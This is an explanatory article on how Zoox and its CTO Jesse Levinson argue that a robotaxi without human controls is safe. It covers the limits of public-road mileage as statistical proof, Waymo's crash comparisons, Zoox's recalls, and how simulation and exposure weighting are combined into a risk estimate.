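# Jesse Levinson on simulation, test tracks and road miles as proof that a robotaxi is safe

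## Levinson, Zoox and the problem of proving a driverless car safe

Jesse Levinson is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary that runs a taxi service with driverless electric vehicles, or robotaxis, of its own design. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can take over if the software makes a mistake, and Zoox needs good evidence that the software is safe before it carries passengers. Since 2017 Levinson has argued that miles driven on public roads cannot provide enough evidence on their own, because the worst crashes are so rare. He thinks a developer has to combine road data with computer simulation and tests on private tracks to produce a measured estimate of risk.

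After Princeton, Levinson earned a doctorate at Stanford under the roboticist Sebastian Thrun. He led the university's self-driving team for five years, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Jesse Levinson*. He also wrote algorithms for Stanford's entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency in which driverless cars had to cope with other moving cars on a city-like course. The entry won $1 million.

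Levinson described that work in *The Challenges of Full-Stack AV Development With Jesse Levinson of Zoox* (2021), a talk for the data company Scale AI. DARPA gave the teams a coarse map and no chance to practice. Stanford's software compared what its laser sensors (lidar) detected, such as curbs and painted lane lines, with their positions on the map. It then gave the planning software a range of possible positions across the lane, each with a probability, instead of one position treated as certain. Levinson later argued about safety in much the same way, offering an estimate with its uncertainty instead of a yes or no.

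In 2014 he and a co-founder started Zoox, with the idea that a shared fleet of self-driving electric vehicles could free people in cities from owning cars. Amazon bought the company in 2020 for $1.2 billion, according to the Associated Press in Newsday's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox has since operated as an independent company inside Amazon, as GeekWire put it in a 2021 podcast interview with Levinson. He is still co-founder and chief technology officer, the title he has in a March press document from Zoox (2026), which names Aicha Evans as chief executive, and in Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026), published that August.

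### The robotaxi and the test cars

The robotaxi seats four people in two rows that face each other. It drives equally well in either direction and has a top speed of 75 miles per hour. It has sensors at all four corners. Levinson said in 2021 that these combine cameras, radar and lidar, partly so that the vehicle will detect an obstacle even when the software cannot identify it. In June 2026 Zoox showed a version meant for large-scale production, which Moon (2026) covered for Engadget in *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car*.

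Zoox also drives ordinary cars, for years mostly Toyota Highlanders, fitted with its own sensors and software. These test cars keep their steering wheels, and each has a safety driver who watches the automated system and can take over. Zoox has used these cars to map new cities and learn how people there drive.

Miles driven in a test car show how the software and sensors behave in real traffic, but a human is there to catch mistakes, and the car's brakes, steering and body are different from the robotaxi's. Driverless miles, driven on public roads with no safety driver in the vehicle, are a harder test, but the company can collect them only after deciding that the risk is acceptable.

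Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had an easier path to proving its cars safe because they are modified conventional cars. It could run them for millions of miles with a safety driver and then remove the driver. Qi Hommes, Zoox's vice president in charge of system design and mission assurance, explained the contrast in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, published in August 2026. Without human controls, Hommes said, Zoox needed "a more analytical simulation, data-based approach". This matters for judging Levinson's case because the design of Zoox's vehicle rules out much supervised testing. That gives the company a commercial interest in the view that supervised miles are not the only way to prove safety, though it doesn't make the view wrong.

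### Who decides that a vehicle is ready

In the United States, the company that builds a driverless car mostly decides whether it is safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. Regulators wrote most of these standards decades ago, assuming a person would be driving. No federal standard covers how well driving software must handle a junction or a child near the curb. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects to have the first standards for automated driving systems by the end of the Trump administration.

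Until then, the agency acts mainly through investigations and recalls after something has gone wrong. States also require their own permits. California, for example, requires a company to get approval from both its Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission before charging for driverless rides.

Zoox did need federal permission to operate commercially, because its vehicle lacks equipment that the standards require. Until July 2026 it could carry passengers only free of charge, as part of testing. On July 29 NHTSA granted an exemption that allows commercial use, the first for a robotaxi without human controls. Morrison told Reuters that it covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge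 for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, gives the same annual cap, but the Associated Press reported a total of 2,500 vehicles over the two years.

The exemption requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep all its remote operators in the United States. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

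The exemption is weak evidence about how a Zoox drives. NHTSA found the robotaxi as safe as an equivalent vehicle that meets the waived standards, but those standards cover equipment. The finding is therefore decent evidence that lacking a rearview mirror doesn't make a Zoox less safe. Morrison said separately that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving would work properly.

Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told the Associated Press that there "really was no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plan. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, complains more broadly that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate.

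In August 2026 Zoox published the framework of its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders can now inspect Zoox's method, but Axios noted that the framework relies on the company's own assumptions and is not an independent certification.

### From test cars to paid rides

The main dates are these:

- **2017:** Zoox began testing its technology in San Francisco, by Evans's account in CleanTechnica's *Zoox Becomes 2nd (or 3rd?) Robotaxi Operator in San Francisco* (2025).
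- **2019:** Zoox drove in Las Vegas for the first time. Levinson said two years later that the first trip, several miles long, needed no takeovers.
- **December 2020:** Zoox unveiled the robotaxi.
- **February 2023:** The robotaxi carried Zoox employees on public roads in Foster City, California, with no safety driver.
- **September 2025:** Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas, along the Strip.
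- **November 2025:** Free rides began in parts of San Francisco for people on a waiting list, as Newsday reported.
- **March 2026:** Zoox announced larger service areas in both cities. It also said it would start in Austin and Miami with rides for employees, their families and friends, according to Insurance Journal's *Zoox to Widen Robotaxi Footprint With San Francisco, Vegas Expansion* (2026).
- **July 2026:** Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles to correct software that might not detect heavy smoke. Later that month NHTSA granted the exemption.
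- **August 2026:** Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas.
- **September 2026:** Zoox started its first airport service, which Williams (2026), in *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*, reported.
- **November 2026:** The robotaxi began driving in Santa Monica, with rides only for employees, their families and friends, as Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, described.
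- **December 2026:** Zoox added eight San Francisco neighborhoods and extended its hours to run from 7 am to 2 am.

The San Francisco service is still free and limited to members of an early-rider program, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*. Las Vegas remains the only city where Zoox charges for rides.

Zoox's fleet is small. Fortune (2025) counted about 50 robotaxis across Las Vegas and San Francisco in December 2025. By September 2026 Zoox had about 100, while Waymo had nearly 4,000, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

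Zoox's mileage has grown faster than its fleet. Levinson said on December 8, 2025 that the robotaxis had passed 1 million autonomous miles the week before. The total was nearly 2 million by the following spring, according to EV Magazine's *Zoox Robotaxi is Expanding in Las Vegas and San Francisco*, and Hommes put it at 3 million in August 2026. Zoox says roughly 1 million people have ridden in its vehicles, though that figure is better evidence of popularity than of safety.

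### Three kinds of evidence and one delivery truck

The easiest way to tell simulation, closed-course testing and public-road driving apart is to follow one situation through all three. Levinson gave a good example in his 2021 talk, a delivery truck double-parked on a city street. A car coming up behind has to recognize that the truck is not just waiting in traffic and then go around it, which can mean crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane.

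Zoox's first software for getting past parked vehicles handled a single vehicle, and Levinson estimated that it worked 80 or 90 percent of the time. The engineers considered listing every possible arrangement, but two trucks would need one set of rules, three trucks another, and oncoming traffic would multiply the number of rules. They moved to a more general planner that searches for a path whenever something blocks the road. Testing remains a problem because there are too many arrangements to list in code or check one by one on the street.

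Simulation means running the driving software in a computer model of traffic, sometimes with artificial sensor data. Engineers can shift a truck a foot to the left, speed up an oncoming car or have a courier step out from behind the truck, and run each variant. Levinson talked about running 10,000, 100,000 or a million scenarios every time the software changes, to measure what improved and what got worse.

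In a related method, log replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data from real drives into a new version of the software. The recorded road users can't react to what the new version does. If it pulls out around the truck a second earlier than the old version did, the oncoming car won't brake, because it had no reason to when the recording was made. Developers therefore also use smart agents, which are simulated road users that react to the robotaxi.

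A closed course is a private test site where staff can stage a situation. The truck is real, and a dummy can stand in for the courier. Engineers can measure whether the sensors detect the dummy, how hard the vehicle brakes and where it stops, without putting the public at risk. They can repeat the test dozens or perhaps hundreds of times, but nowhere near a million.

Driving on public roads is useful because nothing is staged, so the cars encounter things that no engineer thought to model. Levinson recalled that Zoox's cars came across pedicabs, which are small pedal-powered passenger carts, in San Francisco. The software detected them as obstacles and avoided driving into them, but it predicted their movements poorly until engineers taught it to recognize them.

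Road driving also provides data on exposure, which is how often a given situation occurs per mile of real driving. A simulator can generate a million double-parked trucks without showing how often a robotaxi will encounter one on real roads. Exposure also varies by place. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive, and when a company expands it, exposure figures from the old territory may no longer hold.

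Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotaxi encounters a double-parked vehicle once every 4 miles according to road data, and that simulation, checked against track tests, predicts one collision in every 2 million attempts to pass. Then this situation should cause a collision about once in 8 million miles (4 × 2,000,000). If the simulator underestimates the collision rate by a factor of ten, the true figure is once in 800,000 miles. The final estimate is wrong by the same factor as the simulated collision rate, even if the count of double-parked vehicles is accurate.

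Hommes said that Zoox does a similar sum for the whole system, adding up the risks from hardware, software and operations. Its main risk measure, CIF, is the predicted number of miles per collision, per injury and per fatality. Zoox compares these predictions with the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, which it derives from public US crash data adjusted for where its robotaxis operate. Its stated goal is to be "significantly safer" than those drivers.

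### Where Levinson has addressed the question

Levinson's public statements on proving safety span nine years, during which Zoox's circumstances changed considerably. He spoke at Stanford in 2017, when the company had only test cars. He gave the Scale AI talk and the GeekWire interview in 2021, after Amazon bought Zoox, and in 2022 he appeared at re:MARS, Amazon's conference on machine learning and robotics.

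At TechCrunch Disrupt in October 2024, Levinson announced that Zoox would send dozens of robotaxis to San Francisco and Las Vegas within weeks, at first for employees, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Zoox to launch robo-taxi service in San Francisco and Las Vegas* (2024). In 2025 he spoke at HumanX, an AI industry conference, and on June 25 at a symposium of Society for Science, an education charity. On December 8, three months into the public service in Las Vegas, he appeared at Fortune Brainstorm AI (Gerut, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*, 2025).

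Levinson's most recent remarks, from December 4, 2026, come second-hand from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, in *Zoox创始人：Robotaxi竞赛后发优势更显著* (2026). He reportedly said that being first is not necessarily an advantage in this business. Profit requires thousands of vehicles, but the more miles a fleet drives, the likelier an accident becomes, and an accident can damage public trust or bring tighter regulation. He was discussing the business risk of driving more miles, not how much those miles can prove.

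## What public-road miles can and cannot show

Levinson makes two arguments about road miles that are easy to confuse. He thinks driving is a slow way to collect the rare situations that software has to learn to handle. He also thinks no company can drive enough miles to prove by mileage alone that a new version of its software is safe. The second argument is much stronger because anyone can check it with simple arithmetic.

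### Learning from miles

In May 2017 Levinson and Tim Kentley-Klay, his co-founder and then Zoox's chief executive, took questions at Stanford. One of them said that companies with big fleets drive so much to see what happens when something goes badly wrong, not to see 7 billion cars instead of 2 billion. He called driving "not a very efficient way to get corner cases", which are rare and difficult situations. Waymo had driven a few million miles by then and, he thought, had publicly mentioned a few dozen really strange events. That is very roughly one per 100,000 miles.

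The transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone* (2017), does not label the speakers, but the answer is probably Levinson's because it is technical and matches what he said later. A different speaker, probably Kentley-Klay, then added that driving a million miles by hand after a code change would not be practical with 10,000 robotaxis in a city. He said that even a company that did so might not learn anything from the miles.

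The founder who talked about corner cases also explained that they are rare because a failure usually involves two or three things going wrong together, such as a strange object and a broken sensor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets a certain strange object once in 10,000 miles and has a faulty sensor during one mile in 10,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 100 million miles.

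In his 2021 talk for Scale AI, Levinson said that software trained on 8 million examples of cars will be much better than software trained on 8,000, but that 80 million examples won't make it much better again. Beyond a certain point, he said, more data mainly adds rare cases. He thought Zoox could create those in simulation, and that they mattered less for a vehicle with several kinds of sensor. This argument favored Zoox, which had hundreds of vehicles rather than hundreds of thousands. Levinson admitted that getting rare cases overnight from a huge fleet would be "a pretty cool thing to be able to do".

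These diminishing returns apply to training but not to proof, because doubling the miles driven without a death always halves the highest plausible death rate. Proof still takes a great many miles. Levinson said that even if someone built a good camera-only system, showing that it was good enough would take "many, many billions of miles per release" or a nearly perfect simulator, and he thought neither was feasible. Zoox tries to make proof easier by combining sensors that are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time.

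At the HumanX conference in March 2025, Levinson said that a driverless car has to work 99.9 percent of the time, with "a lot of nines", according to PYMNTS's *Zoox CTO*. Americans drive about 99.9999988 percent of their miles without a death.

### How far is far enough?

Levinson said at Stanford in 2017 that 40,000 Americans die in car accidents every year (Stanford eCorner, *Safety and Self-Driving Cars*). Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was about 1.2.

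Suppose a robotaxi is involved in deaths at an average rate of *r* per mile, and that the deaths are independent. The chance of driving *N* miles without a death is e^(−*rN*). If that chance is below 5 percent for some value of *r*, a record of *N* miles without a death lets us reject that value with 95 percent confidence. Setting e^(−*rN*) = 0.05 gives *rN* = ln 20, or about 3. So after *N* miles with no deaths, the highest rate we can't reject is about 3/*N*.

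The same formula works for any event. If Zoox's first Las Vegas trip, which had no takeovers, was 5 miles long, it ruled out only a takeover rate above 3/5 per mile, or one every 1.7 miles. Levinson himself cautioned that the trip didn't mean Zoox could "drive a billion times with no interventions".

Showing that a robotaxi is at least as safe as human drivers requires 3/*N* to fall to the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which takes 250 million miles without a death. If the human rate is 1.1 instead, it takes about 273 million.

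Even a good robotaxi could easily fail this test. One as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. One with a fifth as many deaths per mile would have a 55 percent chance. A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise the required distance to about 395 million miles. To prove that the robotaxi has 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the company would need 1.25 billion miles without a death.

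Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the best-known version of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using American crash rates from 2013. They also worked out how far a fleet must drive to record the 96 or so events needed to measure its own rate to within 20 percent.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no events needed to match it | Miles needed to measure a similar rate to within 20% |
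|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, about the size of Zoox's robotaxi fleet today, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Measuring the rates of injuries and minor crashes takes far fewer miles because they are far more common. A company can therefore learn a lot about its minor crashes while still having almost no direct evidence about its rate of deaths.

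The calculation also assumes that *r* stays the same, but each software release can change it. If engineers treated every release as a new driver, they would have to restart the count each time. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire, so 250 million miles would take it more than 14 months. But most of the code carries over from one release to the next, so the old miles are still some evidence about the new release. To decide how much those miles should count, engineers need evidence about what the new code changed, which a mileage total can't provide.

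### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence against skepticism about miles comes from Waymo. The company compares its crashes per driverless mile, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period. By the end of March 2026, it had more than 220 million miles to analyze. Waymo (2026) found 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer causing any reported injury. The total reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June, according to Waymo's data page.

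The difference in injury crashes is far too big to be luck. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 220 million miles of human driving would result in about 170 reported injuries. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile in its own four-city comparison.

The IIHS results varied by city, though. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes of all kinds in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin its crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. A national average would hide these differences, and they are a good reason for Zoox not to assume that results from the Las Vegas Strip will hold elsewhere.

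Researchers also have to estimate how many crashes human drivers never report. IIHS estimates that police never hear about roughly half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this. If its correction is about as large as the IIHS estimate implies, removing it would shrink Waymo's advantage from 82 percent to about 73 percent. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but Waymo has the lower injury crash rate with or without the correction.

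The type of road is a more serious limit. Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so the comparison doesn't tell us how well its cars drive on freeways. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways. Days later Waymo issued two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and situations where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Its cars had a very good average over more than 220 million miles but still had serious faults in particular situations.

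Waymo's record is also weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries, because the 94 percent figure combines serious injuries with deaths. Human drivers at the national rate would have had about 3.3 deaths in 271.3 million miles, which is barely enough to test the death rate separately.

I conclude that road miles can prove a great deal after deployment. Waymo's record is excellent evidence that its cars have injured fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have. But Waymo could collect that evidence only after removing the driver. The company calls the data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through its safety case. Levinson agrees with Waymo on this point. Zoox can't use Waymo's record to show that its own robotaxi is safe, because its vehicle, sensors and software are all different.

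### What Zoox can check with 3 million miles

Zoox has driven 3 million miles, about 1 percent of Waymo's total. Even with no deaths, that distance is only enough to rule out death rates above one per million miles, which is about 83 times the human rate. A robotaxi ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 70 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

Qi Hommes nevertheless told Axios in August 2026 that Zoox had enough real-world data to have "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction". Hommes said Zoox started with a small fleet and kept comparing the robotaxis' performance with its predictions. This is a sensible way to use miles, because a company that can check a forecast against road data doesn't have to prove safety from scratch.

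Comparing predictions with road results tests forecasts of common events much better than forecasts of rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Zoox predicts one minor collision every 100,000 miles. If that is right, it should have about 30 in 3 million miles, and chance would usually keep the count between 19 and 41. If the true rate were twice as high, there would be about 60, and Zoox would notice. Now suppose it predicts one death every 500 million miles. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, Zoox would have a 94 percent chance of seeing no deaths in those 3 million miles, so a record without deaths would be little evidence that the prediction was accurate.

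In the RAND table, showing that a robotaxi fleet matches the human injury rate takes 3.9 million miles without an injury. Zoox has driven less than that and has had at least one injury. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped robotaxi and suffered minor injuries. With one injury, the required distance rises to about 6.2 million miles.

Hommes's confidence is therefore reasonable for minor collisions, premature for injuries and, for deaths, unsupported by the miles driven. Zoox could still have good grounds for its fatality forecast, but only from its model of how minor collisions relate to deadly ones. Outsiders can't check even the claim about minor collisions. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox has not published its fleet's current risk estimate or defined how much safer than a human counts as "significantly safer".

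Road miles are also the best source of data on how often a robotaxi meets a given situation, at least for common situations. If it passes a double-parked vehicle every 4 miles, 3 million miles contain 750,000 examples. The data are much less precise for rare situations. If something has happened once in 3 million miles, its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from once in about 540,000 miles to once in about 118 million.

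### Failures that appeared on the road

Zoox had this kind of single event on June 20, 2026. An empty robotaxi came upon heavy smoke hiding an active fire scene that nobody had closed off with cones. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it reversed out. Zoox described the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) and said it had found no injuries and no other events like it.

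The faulty software had been on public roads since April 23. Zoox released a fix to the fleet on July 15 and filed the recall the next day. NHTSA had reason to care about one harmless incident because, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), its top official had warned the week before of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

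This was Zoox's fifth software recall since March 2025, according to NHTSA's filings, although The Next Web called it the fourth in about 13 months. The others also began with an event on a public road.

In April 2024, two Zoox test cars with safety drivers aboard braked unnecessarily hard, and a motorcycle ran into the back of each. Zoox told NHTSA that it didn't think the braking was a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the harm was minor, but it filed a recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position". NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the summary that closed the agency's investigation, reports four crashes.

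On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. The software could predict with too much confidence that a car edging out of a driveway would keep going, and at more than 40 miles per hour the robotaxi might then be unable to avoid it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), affected software had been in use since August 2024, so Zoox had driven with the problem for eight months before this collision led to a recall.

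The e-scooter collision happened a month later. The rider fell beside the robotaxi, which then began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stopped or barely moving vehicle could lose track of a person lying right next to it.

Zoox's December 2025 recall began with a robotaxi that made a wide turn and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its road data and found 62 needless lane-line crossings at or near intersections between late August and early December. None caused a collision. Zoox listed the software's mislabeling of double-parked vehicles as one of the causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). In 2021 Levinson had used double parking as his example of a problem that sounded daunting but turned out not to be very hard.

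Levinson also said in 2021 that Zoox had not met anything completely unforeseeable. That may still be true, since engineers can easily imagine smoke near a fire, a car creeping out of a driveway or a rider on the ground. But Zoox's tests before release had not caught its faults in handling these situations, and driving exposed them. I think the best argument for road miles is that they reveal mistakes in what a company believes it has covered.

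### Why 123 collisions do not give a crash rate

NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, according to The Next Web. That count includes test cars as well as robotaxis, so it can sound worse than it is for a small fleet. Levinson said in June 2025 that the test cars collect "millions and millions of miles of data", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on autonomous vehicle safety*.

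Dividing 123 collisions by the nearly 2 million miles the robotaxis had driven at the time gives about one collision every 16,000 miles. But the public doesn't know how many miles the test cars drove. If they had driven another 10 million miles, a hypothetical figure, the rate would be about one every 98,000 miles, a sixth as high.

A crash count can mislead if it ignores the miles driven. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that its crash rate per mile fell.

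Many logged collisions are also weak evidence about the software. In March 2026 a Zoox test car in San Francisco stopped for a reversing pickup truck, and another car backed into the Zoox even though it honked. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30610-14663* records property damage and no injuries. California requires reports of any property damage from robotaxi collisions, while human drivers typically need to report a crash to the police only above about $1,000 of damage, as IIHS notes. Comparing robotaxi and human crash counts directly would therefore make almost any robotaxi look dangerous.

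Such reports are still worth keeping, because a crash that looks like someone else's mistake can expose a defect. Zoox's hard braking, for example, contributed to collisions in which a motorcycle hit the test car from behind.

Regulators could fix the problem of missing mileage. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their miles or whether a human driver was aboard for them, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. California collects more, and Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, an index of Zoox's filings there for the second quarter of 2026, lists 50,433 records of driverless trips. But those records cover only one state, while the 123 collisions come from a national database. To calculate a useful crash rate, outsiders would need Zoox's miles by city, by type of vehicle and by whether a safety driver was on board.

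## How Zoox uses simulation, and where it can mislead

Zoox has driven too few miles to measure its rate of serious crashes on the road, so most of its evidence about such crashes has to come from simulation. Levinson said in June 2025 that the company simulates more miles than its test cars drive and can create "arbitrarily hard corner cases", as quoted by CEOInterviews. Hard cases are good for finding faults, but to estimate risk, Zoox also needs to know how often each case occurs and whether the simulated version behaves like the real one.

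### From a list of hazards to a search for crashes

Zoox described its process in August 2026, in an article that CleanTechnica republished as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*. The process starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for things that could go wrong. In one standard method, engineers take each component, list the ways it can fail and trace the consequences. In another, they start from a bad outcome, such as hitting a cyclist, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also look for dangerous interactions between parts that are all working as designed. Zoox uses these analyses and historical safety data to help decide which situations to simulate.

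Engineers then build synthetic scenarios from scratch instead of copying them from recorded drives. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Systems Engineer*, describes a growing library of these scenarios, assembled from reusable parts. Zoox runs the simulations weekly and uses the results to decide whether to put driverless vehicles on public roads.

One such situation is a cut-in, where another car moves into the robotaxi's lane just ahead of it. Engineers can vary the gap, the speeds and how hard the other car brakes. Most combinations are harmless, so running them at random wastes a lot of computing. If one cut-in in 10,000 ends in a crash, 10,000 random runs will produce about one crash to study. Zoox instead uses optimization software to search for the conditions most likely to produce a simulated collision, then generates refined variations around them. Mark Rosekind, speaking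 as Zoox's chief safety innovation officer in Siemens' *Zoox's Journey to Safety with Mark R. Rosekind*, said that thousands of variations on one scenario could take "billions of miles to actually experience".

A search like this produces far more crashes than normal driving would, so the raw results exaggerate the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cut-in in 1,000 leaves a gap of less than 10 feet, and that the robotaxi crashes in a tenth of those and in no others. A test made up entirely of close cut-ins would show a 10 percent crash rate, but the rate across all cut-ins would be only 1 in 10,000 (1/1,000 × 1/10). Simulation can estimate how often the robotaxi crashes in close cut-ins, but only road data can show how often close cut-ins happen.

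### Weighting by exposure

Zoox weights its simulation results by exposure data from its fleet. The basic formula is:

crash rate = sum over situations of (encounters per mile × crash probability per encounter)

Here is an invented example with only two situations, a cut-in and a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden spot:

| Situation | Miles per encounter | Crash probability per encounter | Crashes per million miles |
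|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cut-in | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 |
| Hidden pedestrian | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 0.45 |

The total is about one crash every 2.2 million miles. Cut-ins are 40 times as common as hidden pedestrians but cause fewer of the crashes. If hidden pedestrians turn out to be ten times as common as assumed, appearing once every 2,000 miles, the total rises to one crash every 370,000 miles. That is six times the original crash rate, with the same software and the same simulation results.

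A company could easily make an error of that size by applying an average to the wrong place or time of day. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to treating a child who appears from among double-parked vehicles at school drop-off as an exotic event: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff". A robotaxi that starts serving school streets in the morning will meet many more hidden children than its record on the Las Vegas Strip would suggest.

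Zoox's 3 million driverless miles would be enough to measure both kinds of encounter in the table fairly well. They would include about 6,000 cut-ins and 150 hidden pedestrians, and chance would shift the pedestrian figure by only about 16 percent either way. But they would include only about six of the close cut-ins that cause crashes. With a count of six, the true average could plausibly be from two to 13, so the estimated crash rate for cut-ins could be three times too high or less than half the real one.

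Levinson has a good answer to this problem. Zoox can measure exposure without driverless miles, because people also cut in on its test cars, which have driven millions of miles. The main worry is that people may behave differently around a strange-looking robotaxi than around a Toyota Highlander.

Rosekind hoped that engineers would eventually work out how many million simulations equal a given number of miles. There can't be a single conversion rate, though. In the invented example, a million simulated cut-ins match the number in 500 million miles of driving, but they provide no evidence about pedestrians.

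### Replaying recorded drives

Synthetic scenarios contain only what engineers put into them. Log replay partly makes up for this because it uses recordings from real streets. Zoox uses machine learning to pick out rare and safety-critical moments from its fleet's recordings, then runs its latest software on them.

The recorded road users can't react to the new software, though, and Levinson said in his 2021 talk for Scale AI that driving even slightly faster makes a recording obsolete. A vehicle going 1 mile per hour faster will be about 15 feet ahead of its recorded position after ten seconds, so the camera images will show the street from the wrong place.

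Levinson's remedy was to use the recording only as a starting point. Zoox can stop it at any moment and continue as a simulation, in which the other road users become smart agents with their own "mini planners". Zoox can also regenerate the sensor data to match the vehicle's new position. Levinson said this combined the chaos of real life with the ability to test how a scene would unfold.

This is a clear improvement on plain replay, and it works best over short periods. In the first second after the switch, the positions and speeds are still close to the real ones. Ten seconds later, the result depends heavily on how well the smart agents imitate people.

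The moment at which engineers start a simulation also affects what it can test. If it begins as a child steps out from behind a truck, it tests only the robotaxi's reactions. Engineers have to start it several seconds earlier to find out whether the robotaxi slows down in case a child is there. Koopman makes a related criticism of a model that Waymo uses as a human benchmark, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. He says the model concerns whether a vehicle avoids a crash once it detects the object in its way.

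### Testing every software change

Engineers who teach a robotaxi to handle pedicabs can make it worse at something else. Levinson relies on simulation runs of up to a million scenarios, along with tests on recorded drives, to catch these regressions. Zoox also measures what share of real objects the software detects and what share of its detections are real, with separate figures for partly hidden objects. In 2021 Zoox ran this work on several thousand of its own graphics processors and rented more from Amazon's cloud when needed.

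Simulation's main advantage is speed, because it helps Zoox judge a software release faster than anyone could by counting miles between crashes. After an e-scooter rider fell beside a robotaxi on May 8, 2025, Zoox found the cause, changed the software and tested the change in simulation and on vehicles by May 15, according to NHTSA's recall report. Formal safety clearance took another five days, and the whole fleet had the new software by May 21.

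A million encounters without a crash would very likely mean a crash probability below 3 in a million per encounter, but only if the encounters were chosen at random, and those in a regression suite are not. Testing a million variations on 50 situations doesn't show how the software would handle a 51st. Engineers who use the same scenarios for years may also end up tuning the software to them, so they need to keep adding new ones.

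Regression tests also catch only the kinds of failure that engineers measure. In December 2025, Zoox recalled its software over needless lane-line crossings near intersections. The recalled software was on public roads from March 13 to December 18 of that year, according to NHTSA. None of the crossings that Zoox found caused a collision, so a test that counted only collisions could have passed this software repeatedly. Zoox's 2026 framework lists traffic-rule violations and near misses among its other safety measures, which is a sensible way to reduce this problem.

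### Unrealistic sensor data

At Stanford in 2017, one of Zoox's founders, probably Levinson, described "building the matrix for self-driving cars". Zoox was making 3D models of cities, generating artificial camera, radar and lidar data from them, and running the vehicle's entire driving software on that data. According to Stanford eCorner, he said Zoox still needed a lot of real data.

Artificial images can look real to a person but lack the glare, spray or faint laser reflections that confuse driving software. Zoox acknowledges that some scenes its sensors struggle with are also hard to simulate accurately, and it stages those on a closed course.

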